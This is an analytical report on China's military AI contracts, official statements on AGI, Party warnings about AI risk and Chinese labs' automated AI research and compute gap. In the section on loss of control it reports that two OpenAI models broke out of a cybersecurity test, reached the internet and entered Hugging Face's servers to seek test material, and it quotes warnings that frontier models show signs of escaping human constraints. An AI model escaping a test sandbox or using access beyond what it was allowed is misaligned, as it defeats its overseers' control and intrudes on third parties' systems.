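The PLA publishes many of its smaller contracts, and CSET has used them to study who supplies the PLA and what it wants to buy. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes drones, data processing and virtual reality.

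The 2,090 contracts with a published value were worth $535.5 million in total, an average of about $256,000 each. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. The number of contracts awarded grew by a fifth between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024.

A total of 3,789 organisations bid for contracts, and 1,560 won at least one. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more.

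| Type of supplier | Organisations | Total known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Private firms | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Private firms make up 72 per cent of these suppliers and won the most contracts (764), but they received only 26 per cent of the money. State-owned companies received 63 per cent. The researchers counted a firm as private if it didn't report state ownership, so some of these firms probably have undetected ties to the state.

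The leading suppliers are mostly long-standing partners of the military. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts and the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92. The most successful private firm, iFlytek Digital, won 20. Seven universities with close military links, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, together won 114. Civilian universities also won contracts, including Shanghai Jiao Tong with 15 and Tsinghua with seven. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian database of Chinese universities' defence ties had rated it low risk.

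Requests for proposals give more detail than awards about what the PLA wanted. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, translated them with a language model and read a large subset themselves. Most had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months for the work. None was for a major weapons system. The researchers take this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting widely, with low expectations for each project.

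The researchers did not count requests by purpose, because many were vague or covered several tasks, so their study can't show whether the PLA wants decision support more than, say, deepfakes. It also can't show which projects worked or reached military units. Both datasets leave out classified contracts, which probably include the most sensitive and expensive work.

### Commercial models in military systems

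The PLA also uses AI models that Chinese companies built for civilian customers. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of these contracts. Reuters, which saw the study before publication, could not verify all the tenders but also found military demand for Huawei's chips.

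Open-weight models let a military unit keep its data on its own computers, as they do for hospitals. Some PLA researchers also praise DeepSeek for needing less computing power, which lets it run on weaker Chinese chips. One of their papers says training DeepSeek takes about 40 per cent less energy than training models of GPT-4's class. Such comparisons are hard to check because OpenAI released GPT-4 without publishing its size or the computing power used to train it.

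McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that later requests also name models from Alibaba and iFlytek. They found hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed chips between 2023 and 2026. These show that some units want American chips, although Jensen Huang, the head of the US chipmaker Nvidia, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. The requests don't show how many chips the PLA has obtained. Many other requests require domestic technology.

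### Does civil-military fusion work?

Civil-military fusion, often translated as military-civil fusion, is China's policy of making civilian companies, universities and laboratories help modernise the military. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping had encouraged the reverse, with military factories making civilian goods to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. Xi wanted technology and resources to flow both ways between the civilian and military sectors, and more firms to compete for military contracts. Officials now use the term less in public and have made the policy part of a broader plan for an "integrated national strategic system".

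The Department of War presents fusion as effective, saying the policy ensures that companies and universities give military research "robust, continuous support". McFaul and colleagues agree that newer suppliers are winning contracts but can't tell whether the policy is the reason. China's private technology sector grew enormously over the same period, and many of these firms might have sought military customers anyway.

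The evidence on competition is mixed. Private firms won 61 per cent of the contracts for which the records list their bids, almost the same as state-owned companies' 63 per cent. But the records list only the three most competitive bids for each contract, so they leave out firms that never ranked in the top three. State-owned companies also remain protected from competition for major weapons.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, is one of the best examples of military-civil fusion. It sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, making it one of the first companies outside the state sector known to have supplied a complete military system. Yet it is as much a part of the old defence industry as an alternative to it, since its founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute and provincial governments invested heavily in the company.

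Corruption is another obstacle. Xi has purged many senior officers, partly over corruption in military procurement, and the five-year plan calls for tighter budgets and closer supervision. These measures might lead to fairer contracts, but they might also make officers afraid to buy from unfamiliar suppliers.

Finding a DeepSeek model in a military system is weak evidence for either side. The PLA can download an open-weight model as easily as anyone else, so its presence doesn't show that the developer cooperated or that the policy worked.

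### Obstacles that Chinese military writers describe

Chinese specialists are often less impressed by the PLA's progress than foreign ones. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found that 59 discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and defence industry engineers wrote 16. Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead.

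Data is one of the Chinese military's main worries. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for AI to learn from, and exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some units still record data on paper and seldom digitise it. Different parts of the PLA also struggle to share data, like the manufacturers and hospitals that keep theirs to themselves.

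The authors also consider the PLA's standards and methods for evaluating AI too weak, and a model that performs well in an exercise may fail when an enemy tries to deceive it. They suggest creating synthetic data, developing methods that learn from few examples and hiring commercial data companies.

Many authors also distrust the AI systems themselves. They worry that commanders will not understand why a system recommends an action, that it might fail to tell soldiers from civilians, and that its mistakes could start or widen a war. Newer models have not ended these doubts. According to the Jamestown Foundation, PLA researchers wrote in 2025 that the smaller of two DeepSeek models sometimes made unstable or risky tactical suggestions, such as choosing targets too aggressively. They also criticised tests that used too few examples.

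These articles warrant some caution. Their authors may not know about secret projects, and censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. Some authors also have reasons to emphasise weaknesses. For example, the vice chairman of a sensor industry group described the poor quality of Chinese sensors and then asked for more state funding.

Command is also a political matter, because the PLA answers to the Party and Xi heads its high command. The military's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, has long maintained that AI can't replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the military can hold to this position. The newspaper seems to recognize the tension, since one of its articles, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that military technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

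Senior officers differ on how much decision-making to hand to AI. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in 2026 that algorithms should draw up the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026). Other scholars, writing in the same military journal, preferred that people and machines decide together. China's official position is closer to theirs. In its account of Xi's November 2026 talks with President Trump, China called for AI to remain under human control. But if the leadership wants AI because it distrusts its officers, keeping those officers in charge of every decision would lose part of the benefit.

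### Specific tools and general models

Most of the Chinese military's documented demand for AI is for specific tools that a supplier can deliver within months. A unit that wants to detect submarines needs good sonar data and a specialised model, and would gain little by waiting for AGI. Wanting these tools is different from wanting to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field, in the belief that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance.

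In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a single system, based on a DeepSeek model, that could translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. A better general-purpose model could improve several of these functions at once, and the same model could support cyber operations or propaganda elsewhere in the PLA. The military therefore benefits when Chinese companies build better models, even if it pays for none of their research. McFaul and Bresnick say that, as far as they know, China's best models come from commercial laboratories rather than the government.

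The PLA has good reason to welcome AGI, but these studies found no sign that it is paying anyone to build it. That is only weak evidence against a military AGI programme, which would probably be secret and would not depend on small public tenders. Large amounts of computing power under military control would be stronger evidence that one exists, but the requests that McFaul and Bresnick describe are far smaller. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to use with DeepSeek and Alibaba models, whereas CAICT considers ten thousand or more chips necessary to train a large general-purpose model.

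## Do China's leaders say they are pursuing AGI?

China's leaders have not announced a project to reach AGI before the United States, but they have used the ambiguous term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) in at least three official texts. People who hold the race reading, the view that China's government is trying to get to AGI first, take these texts as statements of intent. Sceptics think the term referred to something much closer to ChatGPT. The sceptics have the better case for the first two texts, but the third is harder for them to account for.

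### One term, two meanings

Chinese officials can use the same phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, for both "general-purpose AI", a tool with many uses, and "AGI", which implies something like human ability. *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary Chinese for artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general or all-purpose.

In a note to *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025), an interview with the AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu, CSET's translators say they usually write "general purpose AI" instead of "AGI" because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition. Zhu may be an exception. He told the interviewer that such an AI must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions based on values. What he describes is much closer to AGI than to a chatbot, but people who read only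 the English version see "general purpose AI" throughout.

Neither translation is always reliable. What officials mean is clearer from the other items they list alongside the term and from what they later do about it.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council's 2017 AI plan uses the term AGI at the end of a list of topics for basic research, where planners ask for mathematical models and theories of "data-driven" general AI. Some analysts at CSET have read the plan as an announcement that China was pursuing AGI, but a government could fund theoretical work of this kind without expecting to build a machine that matches people.

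Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks China's later statements deserve more attention, argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the 2017 wording can safely be read as general-purpose AI rather than AGI. Government spending also suggests that AGI was not the priority at the time. In early 2025 ChinaTalk published a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to AGI. The Skeptic notes that the government put only about $300 million into its AI "megaproject", which paid for dozens of small research projects, and that officials were then more interested in facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation.

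### The April 2023 Politburo meeting

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo stressed developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that almost everyone interested in AI was talking about AGI at the time, so the leaders must at least have discussed AI with human-level intelligence.

Party media often explain a new phrase after an important meeting. The Skeptic looks at an opinion article in the *People's Daily* that referred to this phrase a couple of months later. The article contrasted specialised AI with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do several kinds of task, and said general-purpose AI was still in its early stages. It did not discuss AI that could outthink people.

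Ministries and provinces seem to have understood the term in the same modest way. The industry ministry, MIIT, included it in a funding round alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, about a tenth of CAICT's minimum for training a large general-purpose model. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced their own initiatives. Some covered more speculative research, such as brain-inspired AI, but most of the details concerned healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

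An opinion article can't prove what Politburo members had in mind, and officials may have set small goals because they had few chips. Still, the officials who would have carried out a national push for AGI did not act as if the leaders had ordered one.

### The clause in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The March 2026 plan calls for innovation in multimodal AI (which handles text, images and sound together), AI agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence. It then calls for exploring paths to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The next sentence calls for advancing general-purpose and industry-specific large models side by side, and again uses *tongyong* for "general-purpose".

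This makes it less likely that *tongyong rengong zhineng* just means general-purpose large models. Those models already exist, and planners want companies to develop and use more of them. If the term meant the same thing, planners would be asking researchers to look for a path to something China already had. Qian concludes that the plan treats AGI and large models as separate tracks.

Her argument is good but not conclusive. Planners don't define the term, and they might have meant a system broader than today's models, perhaps one that can also control robots, but still well short of people at most mental work. Many Chinese scientists also expect AGI to need a body and experience of the physical world, so even a clear reference to AGI might not mean what an American reader would assume.

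The clause's brevity is the main evidence against the race reading. It is one phrase in a very long plan, and Qian points out that the executive summary omits it. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a close reading in the newsletter AI Safety in China, describes the wording as deliberately cautious, since "exploring pathways" implies neither an early date nor confidence in any one method.

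Planners used weaker language about AGI than about chips, for which they demanded "extraordinary measures". Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" means convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change almost everything.

### Which document mentioned AGI first?

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. AI Safety in China calls it the first major one since a brief mention at a 2023 Politburo meeting, which it wrongly describes as a study session. ChinaTalk says top leaders first used the term at that meeting. Yet the Chinese term for AGI already appeared in the 2017 plan.

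Most of the disagreement disappears if the Chinese term, its likely meaning and the type of document are kept apart.

| Text | How it uses the term | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, July 2017 | In a list of topics for basic research | The earliest of the three to use the Chinese term |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | As something to develop | The first known use by the top leadership, though in a meeting summary and not a plan |
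| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | As something to explore, separately from large models | The first of the three in which "AGI" is the likelier translation |

Trivium's claim therefore holds only if one translates the 2017 term as general-purpose AI. That translation is probably right, but it is a judgement about meaning, and searching for the Chinese words would lead to a different conclusion.

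### How much should the clause change a reader's mind?

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that before March 2026 a reader thought there was a 20 per cent chance that China's government was making a real push for AGI. The reader also thinks that planners would be twice as likely to include this clause if there were such a push than if there were not.

Suppose that, given what the reader knew beforehand, 20 out of 100 possible Chinas have a real push and 80 do not. If the clause appears in 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, it appears in 16 cases with a push and 32 without. Once the reader has seen the clause, the chance of a real push is therefore 16 out of 48, or about 33 per cent.

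The clause makes the race reading more likely than before, but that reading is still probably wrong. If the clause were five times as likely to appear if leaders were pushing for AGI, the probability of that reading would rise to about 56 per cent. The result depends heavily on how easily a phrase about AGI could get into the plan without strong backing from the top. Qian points out that the technologies listed in the clause closely match those that Chinese AI scientists had already been promoting as routes to AGI, so their lobbying might explain much of the wording.

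### What leaders say about racing and control

In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's Skeptic takes this as evidence that China is not racing. The Believer dismisses it as diplomacy, because a government that was racing would have good reason to reassure its rival. Ding is senior enough for his view to matter, but a single reassuring remark is easy to make.

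Regulation is more convincing evidence, because it delayed Chinese companies. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, then had to wait months for the Cyberspace Administration to finish its rules and approve a public release. China's leaders accepted that delay even though they knew their companies were behind. But the delay affected the release of a product, and a company can keep training its next model while it waits for a licence.

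Xi Jinping spoke more about risk in the summer of 2026. On 8 July he told a national science conference that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly evident, as Wen Ping recounts in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run about 500 kilometres in a day, and said that it should run both fast and steadily. He also said that AI should become a "trusted tool" and always remain under human control, according to an article by Yang Zekun in the *Beijing Daily*.

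Party writers could emphasise either half of the horse slogan. Two days after the speech, a commentator for *Qiushi*'s website explained "steadily" mostly in terms of biased algorithms, misused data and unequal access. In August, Chen Boliang and Li Minrong put more weight on speed in the *People's Daily*. They wrote that global AI development is increasingly "winner takes all" and that moving one step too slowly could leave a country at a disadvantage. They wanted China to seize the "commanding heights" of frontier AI but also warned about losing control of the technology.

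Foreign readers are right to notice that "commanding heights" is competitive language, but the phrase does not always refer to AGI. In May, Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT, cited the Party leadership's instruction to seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications. He also wrote in *Qiushi* that AI was moving from passive training towards "self-evolution" and that Chinese teams could often catch up or pull ahead on key technologies within one or two generations of models. Most of his examples are about using AI in industry and daily life.

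### AI as a tool

Several articles in Party journals in 2026 insist that AI is a tool. In June, Yang Jianlei wrote in *Hongqi Wengao*, another theory journal, that people want AI to extend human abilities and do not want a separate kind of "mind". He warned that myths about AI, from panic over machines replacing people to blind faith in algorithms, could lead to strategic misjudgement. If China's leaders agreed with him, they would have little reason to stake everything on creating a superhuman intelligence.

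Yang calls AI a tool, but he still wants China to lead in developing it. He complains that China has mostly followed Western researchers, and he wants it to take an approach that relies less on adding computing power.

Wen Ping's article, published in *Qiushi* on 15 July under a pen name, is more of a warning. Wen cites Marx's view of machines as extensions of human ability, Confucius, and a story about a skilled butcher to argue that technology should serve people. Wen worries most that AI could come to decide who gets information, resources and opportunities, while ordinary people can neither understand nor challenge its decisions.

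Yang mainly uses "tool" to describe what AI is, whereas Wen also demands that AI remain one. That demand makes sense only if AI might one day stop behaving like a tool, so it is weaker evidence than Yang's description that the Party doubts AGI is possible.

Other Party writers discussed loss of control directly. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test, gained access to the internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. Writing on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan used the case to explain how an AI without malice could cause harm by pursuing a goal too single-mindedly. Zhong wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk and blamed America's market-led policy for paying too little attention to safety. But Zhong opposed refusing to develop AI,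 and wanted work on governance to speed up alongside development.

Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, went further, telling the Party newspaper *People's Daily* (人民日报, 2026) that an arms race could do immeasurable harm and that it would be better to slow down slightly and make AI safe first. An English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), added "Better slow than sorry" to the headline. Publication shows that editors considered this opinion acceptable, but no leader in these texts adopted it as policy.

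### The "intelligence explosion" article

The strongest warning came on 16 November 2026, in issue 22 of *Qiushi*. It appeared in Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (2026), a long article about international cooperation. The byline gives no affiliation, and the name looks like a pen name.

Qing begins with four problems. First, AI changes so quickly that regulators are always trying to catch up, and advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution. Second, AI's risks cross borders. Third, a few rich countries hold most of the world's large models, AI start-ups and venture capital. Fourth, governments disagree about ethics.

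The famous sentence comes at the end of the passage on cross-border risks, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing writes that, even more alarmingly, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during a *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations, and there might even be major safety risks that threaten human survival.

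In the second part of the article, Qing criticises existing governance as slow, fragmented and poorly enforced. Qing also accuses "individual countries", clearly meaning mainly the United States, of using export controls to split the AI supply chain and of forming exclusive groups outside the United Nations. In the third part, Qing proposes better tools for detecting risks, shared research on safety, firm red lines, help for developing countries, and early cooperation on less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief. Qing writes that AI must always remain under human control, but also that countries should leave industry room to experiment, and does not ask anyone to slow down.

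Readers disagree about *zhineng baofa*. Many English speakers translate it as "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could improve itself in a rapid, self-reinforcing cycle until it is far more capable than people. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a review of the reactions, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". *Baofa* can describe a volcanic eruption or a sudden surge, and the more literal word for an explosion is *baozha*. Qing's references to AI that develops and improves itself support the stronger translation. The most important part of the warning is the same under either translation, because the sentence also mentions AI with the wrong goals and a threat to human survival.

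The article's authority is harder to judge. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, and its editors are unlikely to have printed such a claim by accident. But an article there is not an order to ministries, and some readers may see this one as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

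The same issue of *Qiushi* has a much calmer article in the same series, so the editors were not giving readers only alarming views. In it, the philosopher Zhou Guoping argues that AI is a man-made machine, not a new species, and that there is no clear sign it will become conscious. This doesn't strictly contradict Qing, because a machine could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious.

The Chinese press had not been moving steadily towards Qing's position either. Writing in the *Beijing Youth Daily* in September, Yu Yongjie had treated AI doom mainly as a Western anxiety. Yu argued that people in the West fear AI because private capital controls it, and that a strong state acting for the people could keep it in check.

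Diplomacy may partly explain the timing of the article, which came out three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. Its argument that no country can manage AI alone suited a government seeking cooperation and relief from export controls, though the warning could still be sincere. Trump said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's own short record of the meeting gives little more detail.

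ChinaTalk's Believer had argued in early 2025 that people who did not believe in transformative AI would have no reason to fear that it might threaten humanity. Qing's article is therefore some evidence that people close to the leadership take very advanced AI seriously. It is much weaker evidence of a race, since a government with that fear might try to build such AI first, persuade everyone to be careful, or do both.

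### A verdict from early 2025

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won its debate, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no national project that concentrated money and chips on building it.

The Believer did have some evidence. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from "weak AI" to "strong AI" and called AI a commanding height in great-power competition. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who openly wants to build AGI, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. But his meeting with Li was reportedly about the government's annual work report, which then promoted AI+, wider use of large models, and AI phones and computers, but did not commit to AGI.

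ChinaTalk called this a snapshot and said that a different tone in public statements, together with a radical concentration of resources, could signal a change. The tone has since changed. A five-year plan now includes a phrase that probably means AGI, Xi talks about keeping AI under human control, and the Party's main theory journal has printed a warning about human survival.

The plan's treatment of resources has changed much less. Planners promise only feasibility studies for the largest computing clusters and have set no specific target or deadline for AGI. The early-2025 verdict still fits what the government says it wants, though less certainly than before. It is a poorer guide to what Chinese laboratories are doing because, as Qian points out, they can use AI to speed up their own research without calling it a path to AGI.

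## What do China's companies, spending and chips show?

Several of China's leading AI companies openly want to build AGI, and some already use their models to help develop the next ones. They have far less computing power than their American rivals. The government supports these companies, but some of its decisions have made it harder for them to reach AGI quickly.

### What company leaders want

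The most detailed account of one company's aims is an apparent transcript, leaked in July 2026, of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's four-hour meeting with investors. It spread across the Chinese internet after DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in late May. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. They also report that DeepSeek paused a second round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the posts, and that he had told investors in at least one meeting that he would keep pursuing AGI and publishing open models. The transcript's general message is therefore credible, though particular figures and phrases may be wrong.

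In the transcript, Liang treats chatbots and business services as by-products of work on AGI. He says today's models can outperform people when given complete instructions, but cannot spend two months learning a job as a new employee would. He calls the missing ability continual learning. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes the rest of Liang's roadmap, in which AI should start to improve itself once it can keep learning, and robots come last. Liang expects no sudden jump to AGI, but thinks progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours.

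Liang put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the round, about 40 per cent of the total. That is better evidence of his commitment than what he said, because founders have reasons to sound ambitious in front of investors.

Other companies have similar aims. Tang Jie of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces its own more capable successors. Tang also warns that this could create new risks for human oversight. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has long described AGI as his goal.

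Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, wants to build a long-term organisation in China based on AGI, according to 环球网, a Chinese news site. He contrasts this with people in Silicon Valley who expect everyone to be out of work in two years, and says AI has only just begun.

These companies often mean something fairly practical by AGI. Xue (2026), a vice president of the Chinese developer MiniMax, told a forum in Shanghai that his company defines AGI as an agent that can pass "generalized Turing Tests", meaning it can interact as people do through language, images and sound. MiniMax divides progress into five levels: conversation, reasoning, carrying out tasks, innovation and running a complex organisation. Xue said the company's mission was to share the benefits of AI with everyone, not to build a superintelligent machine.

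jacquesthibs describes Chinese AI companies as increasingly "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Alibaba is an exception. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

If AGI means AI that can do human work, a company can pursue both AGI and the government's AI+ initiative, because factories and offices would buy the result. In that case, a founder's talk of AGI is weak evidence for the race reading. But AI research is also human work, and a model that could do all of it might produce much more capable successors, even if the company never set out to build superintelligence.

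### AI that helps to build AI

Chinese developers publicly discuss AI that improves itself. In March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, told policymakers and investors at a state-backed forum in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year, according to Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026). In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a report, *The Last AI Built by Humans*. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes it as a plan for AI to improve without human intervention.

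雷峰网's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, published in October 2026, finds that no Chinese company is yet willing to let a model change its own weights (the numbers it learned in training). Instead, companies are automating the tools and processes used to produce AI.

MiniMax gives an example in its description of the M2.7 model. A researcher proposes an experiment, and an AI agent reviews earlier work, prepares the data, launches the experiment, watches for errors and fixes code. People make the important decisions. MiniMax says the model handles 30 to 50 per cent of this workflow.

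The company also had M2.7 improve the software that surrounds a model when it writes code. Over more than 100 rounds, M2.7 studied failures, changed the software, tested the result, and kept or reversed each change. The changes raised scores on MiniMax's internal tests by 30 per cent and did not require retraining the model. They included better settings, clearer work instructions and a way to detect when the model was stuck in a loop.

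MiniMax says an earlier model, M2.5, wrote 80 per cent of the company's new code changes and completed 30 per cent of its tasks, the technology site Noqta reported. The share of code is weak evidence of how much faster research is going, because AI may write many routine changes while people still choose the experiments and check the results. MiniMax also has a commercial interest in showing how useful its models are.

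Academic researchers have automated more of the process on a smaller scale. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, describe a system from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Shanghai Jiao Tong University that searches for better ways to build AI. Each round has four steps:

1. The system retrieves lessons from the research literature and from its own earlier experiments.
2. A language model writes a new program and explains why it might work.
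3. The system runs the program and scores the result, stopping early if the program is clearly flawed.
4. An AI analyst turns the detailed results into a short report for use in later rounds.

In one project, the system searched for better designs of linear attention, a technique that lets a model process long texts with less computation. It produced 1,350 designs, and 105 of them (about 8 per cent) beat DeltaNet, a strong human design. The best was 0.97 points ahead, nearly three times the gain from recent human improvements. In other projects, the system found ways to clean training data that raised average test scores by 3.96 points, and training algorithms that beat GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, by up to 12.5 points on a mathematics test.

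These are real advances in AI research by an AI system, but people did much of the preparation. They chose the problems and how to score answers, and for the linear attention project they supplied about 150 notes from 100 papers. None of the four steps retrains the language model that does the research. The system contributes to recursive self-improvement only if developers use its discoveries to train a better model.

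Small experiments of this kind need relatively little computing power. Xu and colleagues say that testing one candidate takes tens to hundreds of hours on a single AI chip. At 100 hours each, all 1,350 designs would take 135,000 chip-hours. According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which could supply that in roughly seven hours. Chip shortages therefore do not stop Chinese companies from automating small-scale research. They matter much more when a company wants to test whether a promising idea also works in a very large model.

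### How far behind are Chinese models?

By one measure, the gap between the best public Chinese and American models nearly closed during 2026. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a test of questions, puzzles and tasks, while Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who put the gap at 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year.

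This makes the models look a little closer than they are. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 of 100 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14 per cent more. Only three of the 15 highest-ranked models were Chinese. American companies have released new models since then, and a ranking of public models leaves out any that companies keep for internal use.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, is another strong model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the gap with the United States to "weeks". Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's business. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1, from early 2025, for economically valuable work.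 They also warn against tracking progress with a single set of tests, because each test suits the models of its time.

DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap was larger. In May 2026 the company thought it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and hoped to reduce that to three to six months, according to minutes that Zhang saw. That was before Kimi K3 and V4.1 Flash. The estimates also measure different things, since two models can score similarly on a test that both mostly pass while one is much better at long or unfamiliar work. A gap of several months fits the evidence as of late 2026 better than "weeks" or a year and a half, but it probably varies a lot between tasks.

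DeepSeek's clearest advantage is price. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that V4.1 Flash costs $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak and twice that at peak times. Early outside tests gave more support to its claim to good value than to a lead in intelligence.

Chinese companies come close to American models with fewer chips partly through better engineering. Many of their models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Quantization, which stores numbers less precisely, can halve the memory a model needs. Some companies may also have used distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported attempts to copy their models this way, and Anthropic named DeepSeek among those responsible. Brookings considers distillation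 only part of the explanation, because Chinese companies also publish innovations of their own. To the extent that they rely on distillation, they may find it easier to follow American models than to overtake them.

### Money and computing power

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. No Chinese total is directly comparable, but two of China's biggest spenders had much smaller plans. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, or about $23 billion, the Financial Times reported in December 2025. In February 2025 Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan over three years, an average of about 127 billion yuan, or $18 billion, a year.

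Together that is about $41 billion, or 6 per cent of the $650 billion that the four American companies planned to spend. If all other Chinese companies combined spent the same amount again, the Chinese total would still be about 13 per cent. Companies on both sides may have changed their plans during the year, but Chinese spending would have to grow many times over to close the gap.

The difference is similar for individual data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. It estimates that the Huawei site has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

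| What is compared | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned AI spending, 2026 | ByteDance and Alibaba: $41 billion | Four largest spenders: $650 billion | 6 per cent |
| Capacity of one very large data centre | Horinger | Colossus 2 | 7 per cent |
| Computing power behind comparable results, by DeepSeek's estimate | DeepSeek | Leading US companies | 5 per cent |
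| Parameters in use at one time in the largest models, by Liang's estimate | Tens of billions | 800 billion | Roughly 10 per cent |

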